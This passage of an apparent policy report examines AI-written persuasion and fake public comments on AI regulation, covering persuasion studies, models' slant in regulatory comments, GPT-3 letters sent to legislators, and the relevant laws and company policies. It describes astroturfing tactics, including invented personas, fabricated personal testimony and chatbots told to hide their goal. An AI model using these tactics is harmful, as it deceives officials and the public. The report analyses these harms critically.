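Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this ability does not carry over to the real world. Tadepalli reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency can buy superhuman persuasion, there should be signs of it working by now, and there are none. This is a good argument against very large effects but a weaker one against small effects, which polls could easily miss. AP-NORC's margin of error is 2.9 points, so its poll would not detect a campaign that shifted national opinion by one point. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, more cautiously argues that turning the ability into influence may be harder than having it.

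### What readers do with a warning

In the experiment that Hedrih describes, labeling a message as AI-written did not change its effect, even though most readers believed the label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), however, reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion. The study, run in Britain in July 2026, used a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, another saw a label based on the European Union's design for AI-generated content, and a third saw the same label with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to conceal its goal.

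DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found something similar with 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT tried to correct a mistaken belief each participant held about the economy. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party made ChatGPT 28 percent less persuasive.

People therefore seem to care less about whether a machine wrote a message than about who wants to persuade them and why. Astroturfing hides both, so an undisclosed sponsor probably gains more from hiding its identity than from hiding its use of AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot was correcting an error, but a campaign could use the same kind of warning to make people ignore accurate information about AI companies or their critics.

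### The closest evidence on AI itself

The nearest thing to a test on AI policy is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed people at an event at Harvard University. The speakers were human, and the study had no control group. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60 percent rated the risk from AI higher afterwards and none rated it lower. After the event, 96 percent of the respondents agreed to some degree that AI risk should be a global priority.

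The sample was small, and people who spend an evening hearing about extinction are not typical voters. Some may also have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. Still, the result suggests that people new to the subject change their minds most easily, and AI policy is new to many people. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same pattern on other issues, where their chatbots' persuasive advantage over humans was larger among people who knew less about the policy.

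The AI agents in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) talked with people but were instructed not to manipulate or deceive anyone. An astroturfing operation would not give its agents that instruction.

The effect may also depend on whether a message argues for or against what the reader already believes. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with a chatbot made people less confident in their views on subjects such as housing and immigration, for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident when the chatbot took their side. If views on AI policy respond the same way, chatbots would favour whoever is arguing against the majority, which at present means opponents of regulation. They would do little to strengthen the views of people who already support stricter rules.

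Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could pay one group to read AI-written letters for and against a real proposal, such as a federal law overriding state AI laws, and vary whether the letters appear to come from neighbours or from a named company. A second group would see the letters in an ordinary news feed, where they could ignore them. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the effect remains when people are not paid to read the letters.

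### The slant that needs no campaign

A chatbot can also influence the debate when nobody is using it to persuade anyone, because it may suggest the same points to everyone who asks for help with a letter.

Spangher and colleagues compared models' suggestions with real comments using DOCKETBench, a test that covers 558 federal rulemakings. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched one that a human commenter had made. Most of the rest were on a topic that commenters had raised but made a point that no commenter had.

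Some of those unmatched claims may be good ideas that nobody had thought of. A low match is a problem only if the models are supposed to represent the public's views.

Spangher and colleagues counted how often each of five models agreed with real commenters when both addressed the same point. Four of the models agreed least with labour unions.

| Model | Agreed most with | Agreed least with |
|---|---|---|
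| GPT-4o-mini | Government bodies (68%) | Labour unions (38%) |
| GPT-5-mini | Government bodies (65%) | Labour unions (48%) |
| GPT-5 | Industry (68%) | Labour unions (61%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Government bodies (47%) | Labour unions (26%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Government bodies (68%) | Expert organisations (40%) |

Part of the gap comes from what the groups talk about. Three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6 percent of the models'. Human commenters also disagreed with unions more than with other groups, though less often than the models did. The gap was only seven points for GPT-5, the most capable model tested. All five models are now old, and newer ones may be more balanced or lean in a different direction.

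The models' claims were also milder than people's. Of GPT-5-mini's claims, 86 percent were requests for changes to a proposal and only 5 percent were outright opposition, compared with 30 percent of human claims. This may be partly because the models were asked how a rule should change. A model would presumably write a letter opposing the rule if a citizen asked for one.

Procedural arguments made up 60 percent of GPT-5-mini's claims and 16 percent of people's. Arguments about right and wrong made up less than 5 percent of the model's claims and 27 percent of people's. A chatbot that argues the same way might turn the artists' complaint to the White House about stolen work into a request for clearer definitions and a longer timetable. An official would probably find that request easier to answer, but it is not what the artists meant.

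DOCKETBench covers federal rules in general, so this example is a guess about how the results would carry over to AI policy.

### Do people keep the slant?

A slanted draft matters less if people correct it, but experts often did not in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin from Anthropic and its fellows programme. The researchers asked 50 specialists in cause and effect to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. Unknown to the specialists, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour on each of four technical decisions.

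Participants followed the agent's preference 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The result was less clear for the recommendation itself. The agent's preference raised the chance of a matching answer by 17 percentage points, which could have been luck in a group of 50. People may defer to the agent on technical details but keep their own views about the outcome. An illustrator with strong feelings about copyright would probably notice if a chatbot argued for the other side, but she might miss which legal test it chose for her, and that choice could matter more to the agency.

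The slant can also have an effect without persuading her. If she sends the draft without reading it closely, its arguments go on the record under her name even if she doesn't agree with them.

### Measured bias and intended bias

DOCKETBench measured a bias but provides no evidence that anyone intended it. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the legal and technical writing in the models' training data makes their answers more like the way businesses and agencies argue. If a trade union trained a model on the same documents, it might have the same bias.

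*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue for a side with the same models simply providing information. The models told to argue changed readers' opinions. When the models only informed, any effect of their own political leanings was too small to detect. This is reassuring about how ordinary use affects opinions, but the study did not measure whether models slant the letters people send.

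Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could deliberately tilt a political contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for. In the AI debate, a company could have its chatbot write fluent letters against a licensing law and weak ones in favour, and each user would see only their own letter. The experiments described here do not show that any company has done this.

DOCKETBench treats industry as a single group and does not test whether a model favours its own maker. Outside researchers could test this by asking models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for letters on both sides of the same AI bill, then repeating the requests with the companies' names swapped. If OpenAI's model wrote a stronger case for the bill whenever it would hurt Anthropic, the test would show a bias towards OpenAI.

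Finding that a chatbot favors its maker would not prove that the company intended this, since the model could have picked up a favorable view from the company's own publications. Evidence of intent would have to come from inside the company, such as the chatbot's hidden instructions or the guidelines for the people who rated its answers in training.

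## Do floods of comments change what officials decide?

Federal agencies often change a proposed rule after the public comments on it, but researchers have found little evidence that the number of comments matters much. Legislators and local boards are freer to side with whoever sends more letters, and researchers know far less about how often they do.

### Reasons and head counts

In notice-and-comment rulemaking, agencies must answer significant comments but don't have to count them. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, explains that having to respond helps ensure that agencies consider the comments they receive. A written response also gives the people who lose an explanation they can dispute.

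The duty does not give everyone an equal say. Levin discusses another legal scholar, Jonathan Weinberg, who concluded that officials pay most attention to industry and other experienced participants. In his view, officials have to answer ordinary citizens well enough to survive a court challenge, but beyond that they won't necessarily care what those citizens want.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau once replied to several campaigns with the official position that a rough count of comments for and against might show how interested the public was, but that the bureau had to decide on the facts and the law. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, a study of whether public pressure campaigns work, quotes the reply.

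An agency that issues a request for information (RFI) has no duty to respond to the comments it receives, so it can give their volume as much or as little weight as it likes. A state legislator may vote against an AI bill simply because most of the letters opposed it, and no court will require her to give another reason.

### How often rules change after comments

Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially comments from well-resourced groups. Love argues that these citations help an agency defend its rule in court while keeping the policy it wanted.

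The DOCKET dataset of 42.3 million comments suggests that agencies are somewhat more receptive. Spangher and colleagues found that when agencies responded to a comment, they agreed with it 25 percent of the time, partly agreed 11 percent and disagreed 35 percent. The researchers also matched comments to provisions, meaning individual requirements or permissions, that agencies had modified or added before the rule became final. They then had a language model judge whether the final text borrowed from the comment.

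| What the agency did with a matched comment | Modified provisions | Added provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Used the commenter's wording | 10.8% | 26% |
| Reflected the commenter's point in other words | 11.8% | 32% |
| Neither | 77.4% | 42% |

Human reviewers checked a sample of the model's labels for borrowed wording and confirmed 80 percent of them. If the errors were spread evenly, the true figures in the top row would be closer to 9 and 21 percent.

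These percentages cover only provisions that changed. In the dockets where Spangher and colleagues could compare a proposal with a final rule, agencies kept 49 percent of the proposed provisions unchanged, dropped 43 percent and modified 8 percent. Comments that failed to change a provision don't lower the 10.8 percent figure, so these percentages don't show that one comment in ten, let alone one in four, gets its wording into a federal rule.

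Shared wording also doesn't prove that a comment caused the change. Spangher and colleagues conclude that comments substantially affect regulations, but they ran no causal test. Commenters may ask an agency to correct an error its lawyers had already spotted, or repeat a phrase that officials had used in a meeting. The results can't show whether the number of comments matters, because the researchers grouped near-identical letters before analysing them.

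In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) came closer to measuring volume. They extracted 12,243 obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, from rules the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed, and matched comments to each one. The EPA revised 69 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of the rest.

That gap may exist because contentious rules attract more comments and change more. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the heavily discussed ones had 1.54 times the odds of being revised. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, which includes 1, the ratio that would mean no difference, so comments may have had no effect.

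Whether comments supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference either. The EPA revised 62.3 percent of the obligations that had at least one opponent and 68.3 percent of those that had at least one supporter. If comments worked like votes, opposition should have led to more revisions than support. Some obligations had both opponents and supporters, which makes the comparison less precise, but a large effect would probably have shown up.

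Most of the revisions concerned obligations that no commenter had addressed, and only about 2 percent concerned the heavily discussed obligations. Fan and Yao suggest that White House review, litigation and the agency's own second thoughts may explain many of the other revisions.

Proposed rules change so much before they become final that campaigners can easily take credit for the changes. Leahey's main finding is the title of the paper, *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, though researchers using other definitions find that more survive. By Leahey's count, a group that objected to a dozen obligations could expect about eight to disappear or change even if nobody read its letter.

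The type of request seems to matter more than the number of comments. *When Will They Listen?* reports that agencies writing rules with large economic effects made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests for a different policy significantly less often.

### What a campaign adds

Steven Balla and colleagues studied 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 EPA rules between 2012 and 2017. The agency mentioned the campaigns in its responses, but less often than it mentioned other comments. Its final rules generally didn't match the changes commenters requested, especially those sought by the campaigns. Balla and colleagues think the law explains the pattern, since form letters rarely contain much that an agency has to answer.

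Judge-Lord considers that comparison unfair to campaigns. The Sierra Club's lawyers may send the EPA a long technical comment while its digital team collects thousands of short letters, and both want the same result. Judge-Lord therefore grouped organisations into coalitions, recorded whether each coalition got what it wanted on a random sample of rules, and found little evidence that coalitions with more public support did better.

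Campaigns could still have an effect that the data doesn't show, because groups choose when to campaign. If they campaign hardest when they expect to lose, their campaigns may look useless even if they improve the odds. According to Tran and colleagues, earlier research by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues also found that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content, and that businesses have the most influence.

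Campaigns may also work through Congress. Judge-Lord found that members were more likely to get involved in a rulemaking when advocacy groups had mobilised the public, and that coalitions with more members on their side were more successful. But members sided disproportionately with business coalitions, while public interest groups ran most of the campaigns. Although nobody has tested this, a business coalition with allies in Congress might therefore gain the most from faking public support, since it would give those allies a popular reason to step in.

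Kinnard (2026) studied how the Securities and Exchange Commission treated comments from members of Congress on rules proposed between 2010 and 2022. The commission responded more to better comments, but it was no more responsive to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to other members.

At least one campaign seems to have succeeded. In 2022 Medicare officials proposed to exclude people with Down syndrome from a decision on covering Alzheimer's treatment. More than 1,000 comments, over a tenth of the total, came from self-identified relatives or caregivers of someone with Down syndrome, and the officials dropped the exclusion. *A review of public comments submitted to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services* credits the campaign and calls it an apparent exception to Balla's findings.

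The case shows the value of claiming personal experience, and a language model can easily invent such claims. It leaves unclear whether a thousand letters achieved more than ten good ones would have.

### 32,398 emails to state legislators

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, ran the best-known experiment on AI-written letters to officials, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. They had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, then used those letters to train GPT-3 to write more. A program sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, alternating between the students' letters and the model's.

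Legislators replied to the AI-written emails slightly less often than to the human-written ones, by about 2 percentage points overall. On gun control and health care, the reply rates were almost identical. On education, the AI-written emails got more replies, though the difference could have been due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was about 4 points lower.

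The students' letters were not from constituents either, so the experiment compared two ways of faking letters from constituents, and GPT-3 was nearly as good at this as the students.

A reply also doesn't mean that a legislator will vote differently. Many offices try to answer everyone who writes politely, and Kreps and Kriner did not measure whether any legislator changed position. Each legislator received only four or five emails, so the experiment can't show what 5,000 would do.

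Some legislators noticed mistakes in the emails GPT-3 wrote. One email began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter." Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* quotes a puzzled reply, which pointed out that some names can belong to a man or a woman. The office also asked to meet Rebecca in person. GPT-3 also struggled to keep a consistent political position, particularly in right-wing letters about guns. Today's models would rarely make such mistakes.

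No one appears to have published a replication with a newer model. A repeat would probably find a smaller gap between human and AI letters, but varying the number of letters and tracking what the legislators did next would be more useful. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) set out to study a different question in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*: whether knowing about AI-written mail changes how the public thinks about taking part in politics.

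### How a flood could do harm

A flood of comments could win a vote with support that doesn't exist, delay a rule, or make officials doubt real people.

No public case proves that fake comments changed a decision. Agency insiders in Southern California believed the disputed emails had influenced the vote on gas heaters, but the board also faced pressure from many other sources. In Britain and Washington State, officials went ahead with the vape ban and the income tax despite the suspicious opposition.

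The FCC received 22 million comments on net neutrality, most of them fake, and did not need that many to explain its decision. It gave few of them individual attention and answered others in groups. It took the unusual step of citing some by number, and according to Spangher and colleagues, the researcher Cassandra Handan-Nader matched about 1,200 comments to the commission's responses.

Sceptics argue that the reasons given in comments matter more than the number of comments. Dmitry Epstein and colleagues, quoted by Judge-Lord, describe mass comments as "effectively, votes" and see little value in even hundreds of thousands of them, because agencies must decide by reasoned analysis. Former officials seem to agree. Tran and colleagues report that the 115 former EPA regulators they surveyed valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

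That is a good answer to copied slogans, at least in federal rulemaking, but a poor answer to invented evidence, which a language model can produce just as easily.

Ignoring the number of comments also has drawbacks. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that regulators habitually discount comments about values in favour of technical ones, which weakens the legitimacy of their decisions and favours groups that can afford experts. The DOCKET data are consistent with this argument. Industry commenters made economic arguments 63 percent of the time and law firms made legal ones 67 percent of the time, and agencies have to deal with both kinds. Individuals spread their comments over many more concerns.

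A flood of comments can delay a decision. An agency can group identical letters and answer them together, but it has to read differently worded ones to find out whether they contain anything significant. If a model wrote 50,000 distinct comments and staff spent five minutes on each, reading them would take nearly 4,200 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. A large agency could divide the work among its staff or use software to speed it up, but a small one might miss its deadline.

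There is very little direct evidence on whether floods of comments change what officials decide. Judge-Lord cites a 2008 study of whether rules with more comments took longer to finish, but it covered only nine rules and could not establish a general pattern. There is better evidence that mail takes up officials' time. The Brennan Center cites an estimate that many congressional offices spend about half their staff resources on constituent communications. It also describes how activists flooded local election offices with document requests before the 2022 midterms, which did not require AI.

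Delay helps whoever prefers the existing rules. An AI company might want to delay a new safety requirement, and a safety group might want to delay the repeal of an old one.

Officials can start to doubt real people even if nobody sends a fake comment. *Arguing with the machine*, an essay on Kevin McCabe's website, describes a legislator who gradually realises that a constituent is relaying messages from a chatbot. The essay grants that some of the questions are fair, but says that a representative's job is not to be an "unpaid debate partner" for somebody's chatbot. That reaction is understandable from someone with a full inbox, but it means that a resident with a fair question may get less of an answer because of how she wrote it.

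Kreps and Kriner advise legislators to give less weight to the volume of text they receive and more to polls and town meetings. This would make faking support less rewarding, but it would also favour lobbyists, as Schneier warned in 2021, and disadvantage people who work evenings and can only send an email.

The sceptics' rule of judging a comment by its argument helps more here than it does against invented evidence, because an official can answer an argument without knowing who typed it. Personal testimony is different, since its value depends on believing the witness. No one seems to have measured how much officials already discount mail they suspect is AI-written, so the size of this harm is unknown.

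### Which AI decisions are most exposed

Requests for information on AI are vulnerable to fake comments because officials are still deciding what to do and most dockets are small. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether fake comments had influenced officials. Tran and colleagues could not test influence in the 40 AI dockets they studied because many had not led to any regulation.

Still, the White House's silence on copyright in its AI Action Plan shows how easily officials can ignore a crowd.

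Bills in state legislatures are probably more vulnerable to floods of comments. Legislators may vote according to their mail, and in 2020 some replied to messages written by GPT-3. Washington State's online sign-in system also makes it easy to add names to a hearing record. But a lopsided list does not decide a vote by itself, since lawmakers there passed the income tax even though most sign-ins opposed it.

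At a local hearing on a data centre, officials might take 30 emails as the view of a whole neighbourhood. A council can easily guard against fake emails, because residents can attend in person and members can ask where they live. Most registered voters say they would oppose a data centre nearby, so opponents have less reason to fake comments from residents than a developer who lacks local support. The more likely harm to opponents is that officials wrongly dismiss them as Chinese bots.

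Officials have mentioned public input when talking about AI, but that doesn't mean they based a decision on the number of comments. The White House welcomed the number of responses on its Action Plan but didn't give it as a reason for any policy. Governor Abbott credited his constituents for the freeze on data centres in Texas, but he cited what they had told him rather than the number of comments.

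## Which laws and company rules apply?

Signing a stranger's name to a comment is illegal in many places, with or without AI. Inventing a commenter is harder to punish. In the United States, an organisation can usually hide its role in a letter-writing campaign without breaking federal law. Openly sponsored AI-written text is legal in both the United States and the European Union, although the EU has required a label on some of it since August 2026. AI companies' own rules forbid more than the law does, but only the companies can enforce them.

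### Signing a real person's name

New York's attorney general can sue businesses for repeated fraud, so the state didn't need a special law on public comments to pursue the vendors behind the forged net neutrality letters. The threat of a suit led to settlements. Three more lead generators, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, agreed to pay $615,000 in May 2023. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies That Helped Telecom* (2023) criticized the amount as too small. Including the $4.4 million from 2021, the vendors paid about 59 cents for each of the 8.5 million fake comments, only slightly more than the industry had spent on each.

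The broadband companies paid no penalty because investigators found no evidence that they knew about the forgeries. It is therefore hard to hold a client responsible if it never asks how its vendor found so many supporters.

California makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online without consent, but only if the purpose is to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In the Bay Area case, a prosecutor would have to prove one of those purposes, and the sender could answer that the purpose was to persuade a board.

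Under federal law, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to the government can be imprisoned for up to five years. A statement is material if it could influence the government's decision. A forged account by a nurse of an AI error on her ward could be material, but a slogan submitted under a stolen name may not be, because agencies don't have to count slogans. In Congress, the law covers only administrative matters and official investigations, so it probably doesn't cover a forged letter urging a senator to vote against an AI bill.

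### Inventing a person

When someone invents a commenter, there is no impersonated person to complain, and a law against impersonating an "actual person" doesn't apply. The federal false-statement law might apply if the fabrication was material.

California went further on September 30, 2026, when the governor signed a bill (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026) that forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a natural person appeared before a government agency, sent it information or otherwise engaged with it. The ban covers both stolen and invented names. Like most California laws, it should take effect on January 1, 2027.

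However, the new offence applies only when AI is used. If CiviClick and the Common Sense Coalition are telling the truth about not using AI, it would not have covered either of the air-quality campaigns that helped inspire it. It would probably not cover someone using a simple script and a list of made-up names either, since the law defines AI as a system that infers how to generate its outputs. An investigator has to prove both the false identity and the use of AI, and the second is often harder. The section also sets no penalty, so anyone enforcing it would need to find one in another law.

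LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no votes against the bill in either chamber. Some arguments for it went beyond the evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) quotes the bill's author, Christopher Cabaldon, describing at least 20,000 comments in Southern California as AI-generated. A coalition of local governments wrote that "many" of the people the air district contacted denied knowing about the emails, but the Los Angeles Times had reported only that at least three did. Forged names were a real problem, though, and the committee added the ban on false representation. The earlier version mainly declared that AI systems are not "persons" under the state's public participation laws, and the committee pointed out that no agency treated them as persons.

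Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They noted that Californians may speak at local meetings under an alias, and feared that officials would have to interrogate people to find out whether they had used AI. The final law protects people who use AI for their own dealings with an agency, provided they do so about as often as an ordinary person would. On a plain reading, a woman who comments once under a false name with ChatGPT's help would not break the law, because a real person took part, but she would if she filed comments as 50 different neighbours.

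Other measures fit public comments less well. California's older bot law forbids bots that deceive people about being artificial, but only to sell something or influence a vote in an election, so it doesn't cover a bot arguing about an AI bill. A federal draft from July, the Office of Rep. Laurel Lee's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), would let the Federal Trade Commission seek civil penalties. It would forbid disguised bots that are likely to burden a website, which might include a program flooding a docket. It would also forbid making a bot look like a human user, but only for use in connection with a generative AI model or service. Neither prohibition mentions comments to government.

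### Anonymous speech

A much broader ban would probably fail in American courts. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, who had been fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Court held that the First Amendment protects anonymous political argument, partly because writers may fear retaliation. An employee of an AI company who wants to support a safety rule has the same reason to leave off her name.

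Lying is not automatically illegal either. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours, and most of the justices were wary of punishing lies that cause no specific harm. A law against every invented persona would also apply to satirists and novelists. A law limited to false identities in official proceedings is easier to defend, because those lies can distort government decisions.

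The Court has also accepted some loss of anonymity to keep procedures honest. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), it allowed Washington State to disclose the names of people who had signed a referendum petition, since publicity helps expose forged signatures. The ruling suggests that an agency could ask commenters to identify themselves. But the argument for disclosure is weaker for comments, because they lack the legal force of a petition signature.

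State laws also face a political obstacle. The Regulatory Review reports that the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, including rules that require bots to disclose that they are bots.

### Hiding the sponsor

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbyists to register and report their work when they contact federal officials for a client. It does not require anyone to report spending on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact those officials. It also exempts comments sent in response to a notice in the Federal Register. If an AI company pays a lobbying firm $50,000 to talk to a senator's staff about a bill, the payment appears in a public report, but a $5 million payment to a vendor to produce letters to the same senator may not appear in any.

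In 2007 the Senate removed a provision that would have closed this gap, after advocacy groups on the left and right objected that it would burden ordinary organising. The provision would probably have been constitutional, because in *United States v. Harriss* (1954) the Supreme Court upheld an earlier disclosure law and read it to cover artificially stimulated letter campaigns. Some states, including New York and Washington, already require reports on grassroots lobbying.

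People who do political work in the United States for a foreign government generally have to register as its agents, a requirement that doesn't apply to publicists for domestic companies. The law does little to stop someone in China from prompting an AI model under a false identity.

Election spending is more transparent. Super PACs must name their donors and anyone they pay more than $200 in a year. The super PAC Leading the Future (2026) reported raising $25.2 million and spending $13.4 million in the first three months of the year. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors publicly.

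Even a super PAC's filings may not reveal who was paid to do the work. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a nonprofit that seeks stricter enforcement of election law, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) about the super PACs American Mission, which backs Republicans, and Think Big, which backs Democrats. Leading the Future had given each $10 million. The complaint alleges that both hid the real recipients of their spending behind shell companies.

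| Super PAC | Reported spending | Main recipient | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | $6.7 million | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | 96.8% |
| American Mission | $4.4 million | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC | 94.4% |

Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website, and the Campaign Legal Center found no clients for either outside the Leading the Future network. Yet the super PACs reported paying them for television adverts, text messages and consulting, and Think Big also reported paying for polling and direct mail. A single new firm would rarely provide this range of services.

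Using a middleman can be legal. Under a 1983 FEC opinion, a committee that hires a media firm doesn't have to list everyone the firm pays, if the firm is independent, negotiated its contract at arm's length and expects to have other clients. In later cases, the FEC required disclosure when the middleman existed only to pass money on. In one, a Louisiana Senate campaign had used its media vendor to conceal payments to a phone-bank company linked to the white supremacist David Duke.

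Birnbaum (2026) reports in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* that the super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they follow campaign finance law. The complaint's evidence is circumstantial, since it doesn't identify who controlled the companies or which vendors they paid. Still, the pattern seems hard to explain as ordinary business. The legal result is less predictable, because three commissioners voted in 2022 to dismiss a similar complaint against Donald Trump's former campaign committee, taking a narrower view of when committees must name the final recipient of a payment. Birnbaum adds that the Anthropic-funded Public First network, on the other side of the debate, has also faced criticism for limited disclosure of its donors.

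Fuller reports of this kind would help outsiders trace AI-written text, although the complaint isn't about such text. Leading the Future never named the vendor that apparently used Acutus. If its network's committees listed every firm that received their money, reporters could at least check the list for Novus Public Affairs.

Campaign law offers little protection against fake accounts. According to The Regulatory Review, the FEC declined in 2024 to write binding rules on AI in campaign adverts and instead confirmed that its existing ban on misrepresentation applies to any technology. That ban covers candidates and their agents, so it would not normally apply to a super PAC's vendor posting as "John Doomer".

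### Openly sponsored AI text

In the United States, a trade association may generally use a chatbot to write a comment and file it under its own name without mentioning the chatbot. European law is stricter about text that reaches the public.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. Amendments that took effect six days earlier postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not this disclosure duty, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

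In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly enough to cover politics, public administration and most subjects of public debate. A text counts as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of people can read it. Private correspondence does not count, so an AI-written letter to an official needs no label. A consultation response that the authorities later post online is a harder case, because its author was writing to officials rather than informing the public. The duty does not apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. This exempts a citizen who uses a chatbot, but not a contractor who posts on a public forum under 500 invented identities.

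An exception covers text that has undergone human review or editorial control, if a person or organisation also takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects reviewers to examine the substance and check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval are not enough, and the exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off. The guidelines are not binding, as Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* points out, so a court could read the exception more broadly.

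A separate rule requires companies that provide AI systems to mark generated text so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market before August had until December 2 to comply. Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August. In Techdirt's *deepfakes* coverage, Mike Masnick argues that watermarking will mainly burden people who use the tools properly. A contractor can avoid a watermark by using an open-weight model, while an honest commenter who asked Claude to tidy her grammar may submit text with a detectable mark.

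The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, covers paid messages designed to influence elections, legislation or regulation. Each advert must carry a label and identify who paid for it, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Opinions that a news outlet publishes under its own editorial responsibility are exempt unless someone paid for them. Google and Meta stopped carrying political adverts in the EU rather than apply the rules, so paid campaigns may have moved to channels where outsiders can see less of them.

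### Would Acutus have broken EU law?

Suppose a site like Acutus published unlabelled articles about AI legislation for European readers today, and a language model had drafted most of them. The articles would concern a matter of public interest.

Acutus would have struggled to qualify for the editorial exception. Its automated reviewer would not count as human review, and someone typically spent 44 seconds on that reviewer's suggestions, which looks like cursory approval. The site would have to show that an editor had read the drafts carefully beforehand and that a person or organisation took editorial responsibility. Showing editorial responsibility would be difficult because the site names neither an editor nor an owner.

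Readers would have learned from a label that AI wrote the articles, but not whether a lobby group had paid for them. A better-funded site could avoid the label by hiring an editor to check the facts and take responsibility for the articles. It could then publish accurate articles that comply with Article 50 without disclosing who sponsored them.

The advertising rules would cover Acutus if someone had paid for articles meant to influence a law. Regulators would need evidence of payment, which nobody has made public. Evidence is easier to find for the Act's disclosure rule, since the site's own code exposed the use of AI.

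### What the AI companies forbid

Of the main American developers, OpenAI has the strictest written rules on politics. Anthropic dropped its general ban on campaigning and lobbying content in September 2025 because the ban had also blocked legitimate policy research and political writing.

| Policy | Campaigning and lobbying | False identities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Banned | Bans impersonation, fraud and spam |
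| Anthropic, September 2025 | Allowed unless deceptive or used to target voters | Bans impersonation and political movements that misrepresent their source or size |
| Google, December 2024 | No general ban | Bans deceptive impersonation and deceptive claims that only a human wrote a text |
| Meta, for its Llama 4 models, April 2025 | No general ban | Bans impersonation without consent and presenting the output as human-written |
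| xAI, January 2025 | No general ban | Relies mostly on general bans on fraud and illegal conduct |

A consultant who uses a model to draft a trade group's signed comment would break OpenAI's rule but not Anthropic's. Using a model to write complaints from 50 invented neighbours would probably break all of these policies. OpenAI's ban on lobbying, read literally, might even cover a pensioner's letter to a regulator, although ChatGPT has helped people write such letters since its first months.

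The companies enforce their rules mainly by training models to refuse some requests and by closing accounts. OpenAI used both methods against the Chinese users who wrote about data centres. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a firm selling political influence to several clients had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas. These cases show that companies can catch covert operations on their own servers. Meta has less chance of catching someone who downloads Llama and runs it privately. None of the five companies appears to have announced action against a customer for faking comments in a consultation on AI.

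A usage policy is a contract between a company and its customers. An executive with a ChatGPT account has to follow it like anyone else, but giving money to a super PAC is not a use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's policy therefore did not restrict the Brockmans' donations, and Anthropic's does not restrict its funding of Public First. If a super PAC's vendor wrote campaign material with ChatGPT, the vendor would break OpenAI's rules, but OpenAI would decide whether to investigate, and the rules would not apply if the vendor used Gemini instead. Outsiders generally cannot sue to enforce either company's policy.

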